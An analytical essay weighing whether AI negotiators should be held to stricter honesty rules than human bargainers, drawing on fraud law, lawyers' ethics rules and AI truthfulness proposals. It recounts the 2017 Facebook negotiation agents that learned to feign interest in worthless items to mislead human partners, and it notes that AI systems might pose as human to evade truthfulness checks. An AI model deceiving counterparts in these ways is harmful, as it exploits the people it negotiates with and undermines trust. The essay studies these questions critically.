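# Should AI negotiators be held to a stricter honesty standard than human negotiators?

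## What human negotiators may say, and what a stricter rule for machines would change

In a negotiation, two or more parties exchange offers and statements to try to reach a deal that each prefers to no deal. People often negotiate through someone else, such as a lawyer who settles a claim for a client or an agent who sells a house for its owner. An AI negotiator is an AI system in that role. The person or firm it negotiates for is its principal, and the party on the other side, human or machine, is the counterpart.

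Suppose a seller would accept as little as 100 for a used laptop and a buyer would pay as much as 200. These figures are their reservation prices, which Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, defines as the worst price a party is willing to accept. The gap of 100 between them is the surplus. Any price in the gap leaves both sides better off than no deal, but they still have to divide the surplus, and the split depends largely on what each side believes about the other's limit. A buyer who learns that the seller would take 100 has little reason to offer 150. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?*, a paper on the ethics of chatbots that bargain, says that if both sides disclose their limits, each insists on the other's limit and the talks break down. Negotiators therefore work toward a price through offers, counteroffers and the size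 of their concessions, and also by making false statements. A seller with a minimum of 100 who says "I can't go below 170" is bluffing, which means making a false statement about her own bargaining position. Bluffs can also concern rival offers, deadlines or the authority to agree.

### The ordinary standard

Two used-car conversations in the same paper show which lies custom allows. In one, the dealer claims that nobody can buy the car for less than $25,000 in the area, and offers it at $24,500. The buyer answers with a budget of $20,000. Both are lying about their limits, and neither takes the other's figure at face value. In the other conversation, the buyer asks whether the airbags are safe. The dealer replies that the car has six and falsely claims that professional mechanics recently certified them. Convention gives the buyer reason to believe this answer (the paper calls this an invitation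 of trust), and the lie could get her hurt.

American law draws roughly the same line. In *United States of America v. David Weimert*, Judge Hamilton (2016) wrote for a federal appeals court that overturned a jury's conviction of a bank vice president for wire fraud. Weimert had arranged the sale of his bank's share in a Texas property development. He led the buyer to think that the bank wanted him to have a piece of the deal, and led the bank to think that the buyer insisted on it. Hamilton reasoned that a seller who hides known groundwater contamination commits fraud because the lie concerns a material fact, one about the thing for sale that bears on whether to buy it. By his reasoning, lies about reserve prices, or about how much a party cares about a given term, do not count as fraud. He gives the example of a car listed at $32,000. The seller would take $28,000 and the buyer would pay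 the full $32,000, but after several false "final offers" they settle at $30,000. Each has gained by misleading the other, but neither has committed a crime, because people in a negotiation "do not expect complete candor about negotiating positions".

Lawyers are perhaps the nearest human analogue to an AI negotiator, since they too speak for a principal. Their professional rules make the same exception. Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-504.1. Truthfulness in statements to others* forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact, but its official comment says that a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily do not count as statements of material fact. The wording varies by state. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* omits the word "material" and bars any knowingly false statement of fact or law, so more depends on what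 counts as a statement of fact.

The limits on what negotiators may say are less settled. Sherwood's *A Lie Is a Lie* (2021) imagines a salesman who tells a customer that other firms want his packaging machine when none has enquired. A court could treat this as fraudulent misrepresentation, but Sherwood notes that courts have very rarely treated invented rival interest that way. In August 2025 the court that freed Weimert refused to extend its tolerance to financial markets and upheld the convictions of three former JPMorgan traders. *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, recounts that the traders had placed orders they meant to cancel, to move prices in their favour, and argued that this was like misstating a negotiating position. The court relied on a Supreme Court decision from that May which, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis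 v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025), allows a wire fraud conviction even where the scheme causes no economic loss. The misstatement must still be material, and Weimert won on materiality, so the licence to haggle over price seems to survive.

A lie that the law tolerates may still be wrong. Sherwood holds that lying in a business negotiation is as wrong as lying anywhere else; Strudler answers that people who enter a fair negotiation knowingly accept the risk of lies about reservation prices. People also do not reliably keep to the ordinary standard. Sherwood reports an experiment by Karl Aquino and Thomas Becker in which 96 MBA students played a vehicle maker buying a part that they knew would be obsolete in three years. When the supplier asked how long the contract would last, which plainly mattered to the deal, 2 per cent told the truth, 43 per cent concealed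 it and 55 per cent lied. In *When Is It Legal to Lie in Negotiations?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1991), the negotiation scholar G. Richard Shell cautions that such studies usually lack the legal limits and consequences of real transactions. Still, a fair comparison measures machines against what people do as well as what the rules permit.

### Four possible rules

A rule for AI negotiators could match the ordinary standard or be stricter. The table lists four possible rules, each stricter than the one above it, using the laptop seller as the example.

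| Rule | What it forbids or requires | The seller with a minimum of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary standard | No lies about material facts; many bluffs tolerated | May say "170 is my lowest price" |
| Stricter standard | No false statements at all, bluffs included | May ask for 170 or decline to discuss a minimum, but may not call 170 the minimum |
| No misleading statements | No true statements chosen to create a false belief | May not say "I turned down 150 last week" if the reason was that the buyer could not pay on time |
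| Duty to volunteer | Must tell the counterpart relevant facts unasked | Must mention the failing battery; in the strongest version, must disclose the 100 |

Existing human rules do not fit neatly into one row of the table. The Nebraska Judicial Branch comments treat some half-truths as misrepresentations, although a lawyer generally has no duty to inform the other side of relevant facts. Customs differ too. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* suggests that Scandinavian negotiators may expect each side to disclose its situation fully from the start, which would put their ordinary standard near the bottom of the table. The paper offers this as a broad cultural observation and does not measure it.

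Most of the dispute is about the step from the ordinary standard to the stricter one. Even a paper that defends machine bluffing rules out the lie about airbags. The rules become hard to write further down the table. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for standards on what AI systems may assert, distinguishes broad truthfulness, which includes being informative and not misleading people with true statements, from narrow truthfulness, which means only not stating falsehoods. Evans and colleagues would like AI systems to be broadly truthful, but they base their standard on narrow truthfulness because developers cannot tell what a vague rule requires and outsiders cannot easily see when someone has broken it.

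The stricter standard does not require anyone to reveal a limit. Evans and colleagues make the same point about narrow truthfulness, which almost always leaves the option of silence. But if a seller gives her minimum when it is 190 and declines when it is 100, her refusal suggests that the minimum is low. An AI negotiator under this rule would therefore need to decline routinely, even when the truth would help.

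Another worry is that nobody will believe an honest negotiator. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* describes a third dealer, who opens at $32,000 and truthfully repeats that he can go no lower. The buyer takes this for an opening bid, offers $26,000, and leaves feeling slighted. The paper concludes that a chatbot that never lies can serve both sides worse than one that lies where convention allows. The example supports this conclusion less than it seems to. No lie could have produced a deal if the buyer would never have paid $32,000. If she would have, the dealer could have asked for $35,000 and come down without saying anything false, since an asking price is a proposal, not a claim about his minimum. He may have lost the sale because he left himself no room to make concessions.

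### The Facebook agents of 2017

An early system shows how a machine can mislead without anyone intending it to, and how much the stricter standard would still allow. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, most of them researchers at Facebook, collected 5,808 written negotiations between paid volunteers who had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each person had private point values for the items, adding up to 10. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate these conversations, then used two methods to help it win more points. They had it practise against a fixed copy of the imitating model, reinforcing wording that led to high scores. They also had it look ahead. Before each turn, it generated ten candidate messages, simulated five continuations of each, and sent the message with the best average score.

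Nobody instructed the system to deceive, and the researchers say the people in its training data were generally honest. They still found numerous cases, though they give no rate, in which the system showed interest in an item that was worthless to it and later "compromised" by giving it up. In the dialogue they print, the two sides were dividing four books, two hats and a ball, and only the hats had any value to the system. It first asked for everything except the ball. When its human partner refused, it asked for just the hats and let the partner have the rest. It scored 10 out of 10, and the partner scored 6.

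The system wrote nothing false in that exchange, but its demand suggested an interest in books that it did not have. The stricter standard would therefore permit the manoeuvre, and only a rule against misleading conduct would prohibit it. The tougher style also did not clearly succeed with people. Against human partners, most of whom seem not to have realised that they were dealing with a machine, the version that combined the practice with the look-ahead reached agreement in 57.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 76.5 per cent for the plain imitator. Counting failed talks as zero, it averaged 4.6 points to the imitator's 4.7. Its partners averaged 4.2 points, compared with 5.8 for the imitator's partners. These figures reflect hard bargaining in general, including a habit of repeating the same demand, so they do not isolate the effect of the feints.

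### Honesty and truthfulness

Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had learned to deceive. Whether that is the right word depends on whether the agents have beliefs and intentions. The definition of lying in *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* requires a speaker to assert something she does not believe, and Sherwood adds an intent to deceive and disadvantage the listener. It is unclear what would count as a belief or an intention in a network that selects sentences by simulated score, and people still disagree about whether more capable systems have either.

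Evans and colleagues get around this by distinguishing honesty, which means stating only what one believes, from truthfulness, which means stating only what is true. Checking a system's honesty requires knowing what it believes, but one can check its truthfulness by comparing its statements with the world. They also define an AI "lie" without reference to belief, as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no selection for truth.

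The difference between honesty and truthfulness matters in bargaining. A principal who would accept 100 might tell the AI negotiator that the minimum is 170. If the system repeats 170 to the buyer, it passes the test of honesty, but the buyer has still heard the falsehood that the rule was meant to prevent. Evans and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a company spokesperson sincerely repeats what her colleagues know to be untrue. They also warn that training which rewards both honesty and useful falsehoods could produce a system that believes the falsehoods. A truthfulness rule covers both cases, and under their proposal a principal who causes the untruth can be held responsible. To be fair to systems that make innocent mistakes, they would penalise only "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

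The stricter standard is a rule about statements, so in this vocabulary it is a truthfulness rule, though most people would call it honesty. It is fairly easy to apply to bluffs about price. Their truth depends on what the principal would accept, and a principal who has set a limit will often have written it into the system's instructions. If the principal has never settled on a limit, the rule is harder to apply, because no clear fact makes "170 is my lowest price" true or false.

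### The case for and against

Four arguments favour the stricter standard. First, one system can bargain with millions of people, so a practice that does little harm when one salesman uses it could do a great deal at that scale. Second, the usual excuses for human bluffing may depend on the bluffer having something of her own at risk, and a machine has no stake in the deal. Third, bluffing may damage trust, because people who cannot tell a machine's lies from its true statements will have to discount both. Finally, an AI negotiator's lies may be hard to catch, because a chatbot lacks the facial expressions and gestures people use to judge one another.

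A stricter rule faces two main objections. First, the principal gives up whatever share of the surplus a successful bluff would have won. Second, the AI negotiator must stop bluffing while its human counterparts, and any machines whose owners ignore the rule, can keep doing so.

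## The policy argument from scale

The argument from scale is about machine speech in general. Evans and colleagues rest much of their proposal on it, and the philosopher Christian Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024). They agree that AI systems should meet a higher standard than people do, but Evans and colleagues want systems to stop stating falsehoods, while Tarsney wants them to stop misleading people by any means, including with true statements. Neither paper is mainly about negotiation, so it isn't obvious how much of the argument applies there.

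### What scale adds to a bluff

Scale raises several worries. The simplest is volume, which does not by itself make a tolerable bluff intolerable. Suppose a bluff wins a seller an extra $20 on average. An AI system that uses it in a million sales moves $20 million from buyers to its owner, far more than a salesman could by using it a few times a day. But each buyer loses the same $20, on average, that she would have lost to a person using the same bluff. Anyone who accepts that loss when a person bluffs therefore needs a reason besides the total to reject it when an AI does.

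A better reason is that a machine can choose its statements for each listener. Evans and colleagues point out that speakers have so far had to give up personal attention to reach more people. An article can reach millions of readers, but they all read the same words. A conversational AI system can reach millions and still fit its words to each of them. It might invent a deadline for a buyer who needs a laptop before a trip, and a rival bidder for one who seems afraid of missing out. It could also lie only to the people who know least about a subject, so that the experts best able to expose the lie would never hear it.

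A separate worry is that a single trained system would push every deal in the same direction. Human sellers vary, with some bluffing badly and some refusing to bluff, so a buyer who loses on one purchase may do well on the next. The system would also repeat its mistakes. If it wrongly treated a laptop as having a two-year warranty, it would tell every buyer about the warranty. Uniformity also helps buyers, because a lie that a system repeats word for word is easy to notice and one correction fixes it everywhere. Personalisation removes much of that protection, since buyers who compare notes will find that they heard different stories.

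Finally, a firm that lies through a machine needs few accomplices. Evans and colleagues observe that it is hard to pay people to lie for a firm, because any of them may report it. A firm with an AI system needs only the software, a platform and computing power. They add that legal and social penalties also work less directly on machines, which is part of the argument that a machine has no stake.

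### Scripts, liability and other remedies

Firms can already do some of this with people, for example by giving several thousand telephone sellers one script that includes a false deadline and measuring which wording sells best. The ordinary honesty standard still applies to those sellers. If volume and repetition justify a stricter rule for machines, they justify the same rule for scripts.

An automated seller still differs from a call script in two ways. A script treats callers more or less alike, while an automated seller can tailor its statements to each one. Thousands of employees also know what is in a script, and any of them could refuse to read it or hand it to a journalist. The engineers and managers behind an automated seller might object too, but they may not know that there is anything to report. Nobody programmed the Facebook agents of 2017 to feign interest in worthless items;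 the researchers discovered this when they read the dialogues. So the scale argument looks strongest where an automated seller tailors its statements and nobody who could report a deception knows about it, and fairly weak where it relies on volume alone.

Even then, a different honesty rule is only one possible response. A regulator could cap the number of negotiations one system conducts. This would limit the total harm, but it would also block honest deals and leave each remaining buyer facing the same tactics. Regulators could instead restrict the personal data that a seller's system may use. This addresses the tailoring more directly, although a system can still learn a lot about a buyer from the conversation.

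Liability that grows with the number of victims is more attractive, and it works well for lies about material facts. A firm whose system told 50,000 people that a car had never been in an accident should expect to pay 50,000 times over. But it does not help with bluffs, because under the ordinary standard a lie about one's lowest price usually is not a wrong, however often a machine repeats it. Someone who wants liability to cover mass bluffing would first have to change the honesty rule.

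### Whether buyers can look after themselves

Tarsney argues that people tolerate mild deception because they expect it from one another and understand human psychology well enough to allow for it. Their abilities are also roughly equal, which limits how far one person can exploit another without lying outright. It is much easier, he notes, to take someone's life savings with plain falsehoods than with carefully selected truths. He fears that AI systems will weaken both protections.

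People already tolerate a fairly large gap in practice and skill between negotiators. A car dealer negotiates every day and most customers do so once in several years, yet the ordinary standard lets the dealer bluff. The argument from equality therefore has to be that an AI seller would widen this gap a great deal. That seems plausible. The system could draw on records of many thousands of earlier deals, and it would never tire or need to get home. The buyer would also be less able to allow for bluffing. She has a rough idea of what it means when a salesman says his manager will never agree, but no comparable idea of what the same words mean from a machine. She might learn, but Tarsney worries that AI systems improve faster than people can become suitably sceptical.

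Tarsney identifies some limits to this worry. He writes that most scams deceive only a tiny fraction of their targets, and that great intelligence has not made people irresistibly persuasive. Plato, for example, could not get the Syracusans to adopt the political system of *The Republic*. A buyer who can see the same laptop on sale elsewhere for 140 needs no skill to resist a claim that 170 is the lowest possible price. A gap in negotiating skill does more harm where prices are hard to compare, as with a used car, an insurance settlement or a salary.

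The buyer may also have an AI negotiator of her own. Whether this restores the balance depends on what each side can afford. A firm that expects to conduct a million negotiations can justify spending far more on its system than a person who wants one laptop. But one provider could serve a million buyers, and its system would learn from their deals in the same way. Even a short lead might matter. Tarsney says a political party could gain a significant advantage in an election by getting a cutting-edge system a few months before its rivals, and the same could be true of a seller.

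Evans and colleagues suggest that buyers' assistants could also flag or block messages from any AI system that lacks a certificate of truthfulness. Sellers would then have a reason to get their systems certified even if the law did not require it. This works only if the assistant can detect whether a message comes from an AI system, and some systems may evade the check by posing as human. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose, as a fallback, making the certificate hard to fake, so that neither an uncertified machine nor a person could pass as a certified system.

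If capable agents became common on both sides, the argument from unequal skill would be much weaker for negotiations between machines, though it would still apply to people who bargain without one. Evans and colleagues expect similarly high standards to be useful even when AI systems talk to each other.

### Whether strictness costs less for machines

In the second half of the case, Evans and colleagues argue that a high standard may be less burdensome to impose on AI systems than on people, partly because machines may be better able to meet it. Even expert witnesses, who train themselves to avoid falsehoods in court, make mistakes. A developer might eventually build a system that nobody, including its principal, could induce to lie. Checking what machines say could also take little effort, though how well such checks detect falsehoods is an empirical question.

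Not bluffing is a modest demand on an AI system, which does not need wide knowledge to avoid calling 170 its minimum when its instructions say 100. At least one developer, Anthropic, already aims for more than the human norm. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, expresses a wish for standards of honesty "substantially higher" than those in much of human ethics. The blogger thezvi quotes this line with approval in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. This aim shows that a developer considers the standard worth pursuing, but not how its models behave when a principal stands to gain from a lie.

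Evans and colleagues also think that a machine's freedom to lie counts for less than a person's. A ban on human lying would threaten free speech and privacy, while a rule for AI systems leaves human speech alone. This argument is persuasive for a chatbot that answers questions, but in bargaining the principal bears the loss. She may still bluff in person but not through the machine, which she presumably uses to avoid negotiating in person. The rule hardly threatens her liberty, but it may reduce her share of the surplus.

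Evans and colleagues have a partial answer to firms that fear a disadvantage. If everyone in an industry must meet the same standard, compliance becomes an ordinary cost that firms pass on to customers. This works for sellers who compete with each other, but it helps less when a seller faces a human buyer, because the rule doesn't bind the buyer, who can gain from the seller's restraint.

Evans and colleagues doubt that the market alone will keep AI systems honest, even though people may prefer to deal with honest machines. Much of the benefit of truthful systems goes to society as a whole, and customers cannot detect every violation. Evans and colleagues can imagine a future in which people think it foolish to buy a system that will not lie for them. The incentives for honesty are particularly weak in bargaining, because the principal chooses and pays for the negotiator while the counterpart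 suffers from its lies. A large retailer may care about its reputation with counterparts, but a person selling one car has much less reason to.

### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues propose that a falsehood should count as negligent only if an AI system could have recognised it. Evaluators would therefore have to make two judgements about a disputed statement. They would first judge how likely it is to be false, using everything now known, including evidence that emerged after the statement was made. They would then judge what an AI system could have worked out at the time, including from any information its owner should have given it.

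The benchmark is what AI systems of the day can do, because if evaluators considered only a system's own abilities, a firm could excuse falsehoods by deploying a weak system. Evans and colleagues give the example of a system that sells hats and claims they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. The claim is negligent if almost all other systems in the same trade would have said something much closer to the truth or admitted that they did not know. The seller's motive is irrelevant, and penalties should rise sharply with the severity of the falsehood.

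Comparing an AI negotiator with other systems is an unreliable way to detect negligence in bargaining. If every seller's system has been rewarded for high prices, they may all bluff in the same way, and none will look negligent beside the others. Evans and colleagues foresee that systems in one trade may share incentives, and suggest that evaluators build their own system for comparison. This seems unnecessary for a claim about a minimum price, which evaluators could check against the principal's instructions.

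Statements about the future are harder to judge. A seller who says "150 is my final offer" and accepts 140 an hour later may have lied or changed his mind. Evans and colleagues suggest, in a note, that an AI system's broken promise about its own behaviour should probably count as negligent unless something unexpected made it much harder to keep. Under this standard, a system could not call an offer final and then improve it merely because the buyer held firm. This would rule out the false "final offers" that Judge Hamilton treated as an ordinary part of buying a car.

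### Misleading people with true statements

Critics of the proposal argue that a ban on false statements could change the form of deception without reducing it. If developers still train a system to get the best price and penalise it only for falsehoods, the training will still reward statements that are accurate but misleading. The system might mention the one buyer who offered 150 and leave out the nine who offered less. The ban could even increase deception if people who know that the system cannot state falsehoods become less guarded about everything else it says.

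Evans and colleagues expect listeners to defend themselves by asking further questions, which they call truthfulness amplification. A buyer could ask, "Would an independent auditor say that you have misled me about the demand for this laptop?" A truthful system that had misled the buyer would have to admit it or decline to answer, and Evans and colleagues hope that a refusal would look suspicious. The Facebook agent's partner could have asked whether it really wanted the books. Tarsney considers the idea useful but insufficient. Unwary people will not ask, a capable system may steer them away from the right questions, and some answers can mislead without being plainly false.

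Many definitions of deception cover more than false statements. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses Ward and colleagues' definition, under which an agent deceives someone by intentionally causing them to make a decision while they hold a false belief that the agent does not share. An agent can do this with true statements or strategic omissions. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) does not require intention, only that a system's signals lead people to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system. Dung's *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (2025) requires at least the ability to produce false beliefs in others to achieve one's own goals. By the survey's definition, the Facebook agent deceived its partner if the partner believed that the agent wanted the books.

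### Tarsney's test

Tarsney wants a test that neither requires guessing a machine's intentions nor lets regulators decide what people ought to believe. He therefore compares what a listener believes after hearing a statement with what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has seen all the publicly available information on the question and has had enough time to think. He calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would then endorse, and manipulative if it tends to move her choices further from those she would then endorse.

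Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a laptop model has an unreliable battery. If she read all the published reviews and repair records, she would put it at 60 per cent. A sales pitch that lowers her estimate to 10 per cent is deceptive, even if every sentence in it is true. A rival's warning that raises it to 95 per cent is also deceptive, because she ends up further from 60 than she began.

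The test suits questions like this one, where the relevant information is public. It gives strange results for bluffs, because a seller's minimum is private. For example, a buyer might guess that a seller would take 120, when a careful look at public prices would lead her to guess 150 and the seller would take 100. If he falsely says "145 is my lowest price" and she believes him, her estimate moves closer to 150, so the test does not count the lie as deceptive. If he truthfully says "I would take 100", her estimate moves further from 150, so the test counts the truth as deceptive.

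One could repair the test by adding the seller's private limit to the information the buyer would see. The bluff would then fail the test, but so would much normal haggling. Even an asking price of 170 may lead the buyer to think the seller's minimum is higher than 100. Tarsney did not design the test for this purpose. It is useful for judging claims about the goods and the market, but a plain ban on false statements works better for claims about the seller's own position.

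Tarsney's first practical proposal has a similar limit. Testing a single model directly would take thousands of hours of human work, so he suggests "defensive systems", AI systems that check what other systems say and add missing context. A defensive system could help the buyer a great deal by telling her what similar laptops sold for last month, without revealing the lowest price the seller would accept. It could do much less to check the claim that the seller won't go below 170, because no public record would confirm or refute it.

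### Disclosing the prompt

Tarsney's other proposal is "extreme transparency". Existing "bot or not" laws require a label on machine-made content, and he would add three more rules. "Which bot?" rules would require naming the exact model version. "What prompt?" rules would require disclosing the instructions that produced the content, so readers could see whether someone had asked the system to mislead them. "Original output" rules would require disclosing the full, unedited text from which a statement came.

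In a negotiation, the second requirement could reveal a party's whole bargaining position. A seller's prompt might read "Ask for 170 and accept anything above 100". A buyer who sees it will offer 101. The rule would be far stricter than a ban on bluffing and would come close to the strongest version of a duty to volunteer information. The original output could also reveal the limit if it included the system's working notes about it. Even the model's identity could help a buyer, who could practise against the same model and learn how quickly it concedes.

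Two approaches could keep part of the benefit. The seller could leave the limit out of the prompt and store it in a separate program that reports to the negotiator only whether an offer is acceptable. Or an inspector could read the full prompt in confidence and certify that it contains no instruction to deceive. The second approach would change Tarsney's proposal, because he intended the disclosures for the people on the receiving end as well as for defensive systems. It would also miss any bluffing the system had learned in training, which might not appear in the prompt.

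### Useful falsehoods and the right to refuse

Evans and colleagues concede that a truthfulness rule has drawbacks. They worry most that a government or interest group could capture the body that decides what is true and use it for censorship or propaganda. Their suggested safeguards include allowing systems to state unorthodox views with suitable caveats and dividing evaluation among more than one body. The danger seems smaller in bargaining. Whether a seller's minimum was 100 or 170 is rarely a political question, and the principal's records will often settle it. Capture by business is a more realistic concern, because large firms could press for costly certification that keeps smaller rivals out.

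They also accept that some falsehoods are useful, such as those that protect a whistleblower's identity, a person's privacy or a commercial secret. Their main reply is that a truthful system may decline to comment, as long as it does so consistently enough that the refusal reveals nothing. They would also allow some tightly controlled exceptions, such as undercover police work under a court order.

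A reservation price is a commercial secret of this kind, and a seller's system could refuse every question about it. It would have to treat "Would you take 120?" as an offer and reply with a counteroffer, because "no" might be false. The policy must also cover other facts about the seller's position. If the system mentions rival bidders whenever they exist, the buyer can infer from its silence that there are none.

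A consistent policy of refusing to reveal minimum prices is hard to maintain when each principal decides for herself. Suppose three sellers have minimums of 100, 140 and 180, and the buyer knows that their AI systems cannot lie. If all three stay silent, she assumes an average minimum of 140, which gives the seller at 180 a reason to reveal his. Once he does, she assumes an average of 120 for the other two, so the seller at 140 reveals his minimum as well, and she can infer that the remaining seller would take 100. To prevent this, the systems' provider or a regulator would have to require every system to refuse.

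A general habit of refusal would also undermine truthfulness amplification, which depends on people distrusting a system that will not answer. Both can work if they apply to different subjects. A seller's system could refuse all questions about limits, rival offers and deadlines, so that the buyer learns nothing from a refusal. It could still answer questions about the laptop itself, so that a refusal to discuss the battery would make her suspicious.

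## Whether the excuses for human bluffing pass to a machine with no stake in the deal

The argument from scale works only if a machine's bluffs do some harm. Many people think an ordinary bluff wrongs nobody, and if that is true of people, it may be true of machines. Defenders of human bluffing usually describe it as a move in a game, as self-defence, or as a statement that the speaker never invited anyone to trust. Each defence depends on different assumptions about the speaker and the listener, so each has to be tested separately for machines.

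### Bluffing as a move in a game

The best-known defence of bluffing comes from Albert Carr, who argued in 1968 that business has the ethics of a game. In the passages Lee collects in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, Carr compares business to poker. A poker player may bluff a friend out of the winnings from a good hand, and nobody thinks worse of the game for it. If business works the same way, a bluff is a strategy and doesn't reflect on the bluffer's character.

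This defence transfers easily to machines. Computer programs already play poker, and their opponents have no complaint when they bluff. But the defence depends on bargaining resembling poker. *Of Dice and Men*, a critique of Carr, objects that he treats poker as interchangeable with games in general, when only some games involve bluffing. So although bargaining is competitive and has rules, those rules may not permit false statements.

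Sherwood doubts that negotiators have agreed to any such rule. If they had, he argues, stating the agreement aloud would do no harm. But if the salesman who invents interest in his packaging machine had to add that his claim "may or may not be true", the customer would ignore it. The salesman wants the customer to believe him, at least in part, so he cannot also want the customer to have agreed to the lie.

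This proves less than Sherwood thinks. Poker players openly accept that any bet may be a bluff, but they still take bets seriously because they cannot tell which ones are. A buyer who knows that sellers exaggerate can still learn something from "170 is my lowest price", since a seller desperate to sell may be afraid to say it.

Sherwood's factual objection is more persuasive. Someone who expects a lie has not necessarily agreed to it, just as a commuter who has to cross a dangerous neighbourhood does not consent to being mugged. A teenager buying a first car may not even expect the lie. Sherwood makes a partial exception for the tourist bazaar, where everyone expects lies and nobody needs to buy anything, but not for housing, food or basic transport, or for managers whose jobs require them to negotiate. He adds that business deals, unlike poker games, affect people who are not at the table.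 If a drug company pays more for a packaging machine, patients will probably pay more for the drugs.

Strudler accepts that consent cannot justify lies about reservation prices. He defends them instead by appealing to assumption of risk, the idea that people who knowingly enter a fair negotiation accept the risk of hearing such lies. Sherwood (2025) disputes this as well in *An Unreasonable Assumption*.

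With an AI negotiator, consent and assumption of risk depend on what the counterpart knows. Most adults have some experience of salesmen, but many have never haggled with software and have no settled idea of what it may say. Others, like most of the volunteers who bargained with the Facebook agents, will not realise they are dealing with a machine.

A firm could deal with much of this by posting a notice saying "This system bargains for the seller and may misstate the lowest price it will accept." A firm willing to post the notice has a fair claim to the game defence, at least for goods that people can easily do without. But if a firm refuses because its bluffs work better on people who don't expect them, it cannot say that everyone knows the rules.

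### Self-defence against other people's bluffs

The philosopher Thomas Carson, in *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (1993), imagines a seller who says that $90,000 is absolutely the lowest price he will take for a house, though he would accept $80,000. Carson argues that this is usually not a lie. A speaker lies only when he vouches for the truth of what he says, and people in Carson's society do not normally vouch for statements about their bargaining positions.

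Carson thinks bluffing needs more justification than this definition provides. He holds that misstating one's position is usually permissible if one has good reason to think the other side is doing the same, and usually impermissible otherwise. According to Sherwood, Carson's later work makes this a principle of self-defence with further conditions. The other side must clearly be misstating its intentions, and that misstatement must be likely to cause harm.

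Sherwood replies that these conditions almost never hold together, because a person who recognises a lie will not believe it or be harmed by it. Carson answers that even a failed lie can unsettle someone. Her expression may reveal her preferences, or fear may weaken her resolve. He concedes that his principle seldom justifies lying. Carson's answer is even weaker for an AI negotiator that communicates in text, because it has no facial expression to reveal its preferences. The system might concede too readily under pressure, but its developer could correct that without teaching it to lie.

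Even so, Sherwood is too quick to call a recognised lie harmless. A buyer can know that a seller is exaggerating without knowing by how much. If the seller says that 170 is the lowest price, she might guess that the real figure is 140 when it is 100. She may then pay too much even though she recognised the lie. If she defends herself by falsely replying that she cannot go above 110, she may bring the price back down.

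But she could offer 110 and refuse to move, without claiming that 110 is her maximum. A person acting in self-defence must normally use the less harmful method when it works about as well. This requirement is more demanding for a machine than for a person, because a machine can repeat an offer for as long as its principal likes without becoming tired or embarrassed.

An AI negotiator with no stake in the deal could in principle bluff to protect the person it represents, just as a bodyguard may use force to protect a client when nobody is threatening the bodyguard. But a system that bluffs to every buyer will also bluff to honest ones, which Carson's principle does not permit.

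A looser principle would excuse bluffing by a machine. Sherwood describes a proposal by J. Gregory Dees and Peter Cramton under which the duty to negotiate honestly weakens or disappears when the parties have no grounds for mutual trust. Strangers would then be free to lie first. Sherwood objects, following an earlier essay by Strudler, that the same reasoning would permit almost any injury to a person one has no reason to trust. The principle would also be a poor rule to build into software, because two systems meeting for the first time would both start bluffing in case the other did.

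### Statements that nobody has reason to trust

*When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* offers the only one of these defences written with machines in mind. It says that a speaker lies unethically when three conditions hold:

1. The speaker believes that a statement is untrue, or at least does not believe that it is true.
2. The speaker asserts it to the listener.
3. The assertion breaches a trust, because convention and social expectations make it rational for the listener to think that the speaker has invited her to rely on its truth.

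A lie that meets only the first two conditions is not unethical on this account. The paper also defends lying about reservation prices on three more general grounds: it does not defeat itself when everyone does it, both sides know the risk, and it tends to leave both sides better off. A lie about airbags cannot be defended on the first two grounds, even if it sometimes produces a useful deal.

The definition does not require the speaker to have a stake. It does seem to require beliefs and intentions, since only a being with intentions seems able to invite trust. An appendix to the paper avoids this requirement by borrowing from the study of animal signals. Tufted capuchin monkeys, for example, give false alarm calls to get food away from other monkeys, and biologists call this deception without claiming to know what the monkeys intend. By analogy, a machine wrongs a listener if it systematically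 sends signals that assure her of its honesty and then sends false reports.

The paper's claim that a chatbot that never lies can leave both sides worse off rests on the example of the honest dealer who would not move from $32,000. Sherwood gives an example in which bluffing hurts both sides. A salesman would accept 75 per cent of the list price, and his customer would pay up to 90 per cent. The salesman claims he can't offer a discount, and the customer claims he can't pay more than 70 per cent. If they believe each other, an overlap of 15 points looks like a gap of 30, and they walk away from a deal that would have suited them both. Both examples are possible, but neither shows how often such failures occur.

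Whether the defence covers machines depends on what convention leads people to expect from them. The paper treats this as partly an empirical question and accepts that people may trust a negotiating chatbot on every subject, including price. In its example of an online sale, the AI dealer states how many airbags a car has, then falsely claims that nobody can buy the car in the area for less than $65,000. For the defence to apply, the buyer would have to know that the system's answers are reliable about airbags but not about price.

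Sherwood retells Strudler's story of a bluff that failed between two people. A taxi driver in Madrid looked at Strudler's luggage, pretended to be shocked and said it would not fit in the car. Strudler believed him and rented a car instead, and the driver was outraged that Strudler had not bargained. Strudler thinks such lies can work as signals about price, while Sherwood thinks the lie lost the driver a sale. The misunderstanding also shows how much the signal depended on a convention the two men did not share. People who have rarely bargained with machines are in much the same position as Strudler.

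The paper proposes to learn what people expect by asking, for example, how strongly they believe that a quoted price is the lowest possible, or how surprised they would be to learn that it was not. These questions measure what people predict, but by the paper's own account, trust concerns what a listener thinks the speaker *should* do. People whom chatbots have repeatedly misled may come to predict lies without thinking that chatbots are entitled to tell them. If low expectations were enough to excuse lying, firms could make their lies acceptable by lying until nobody believed them.

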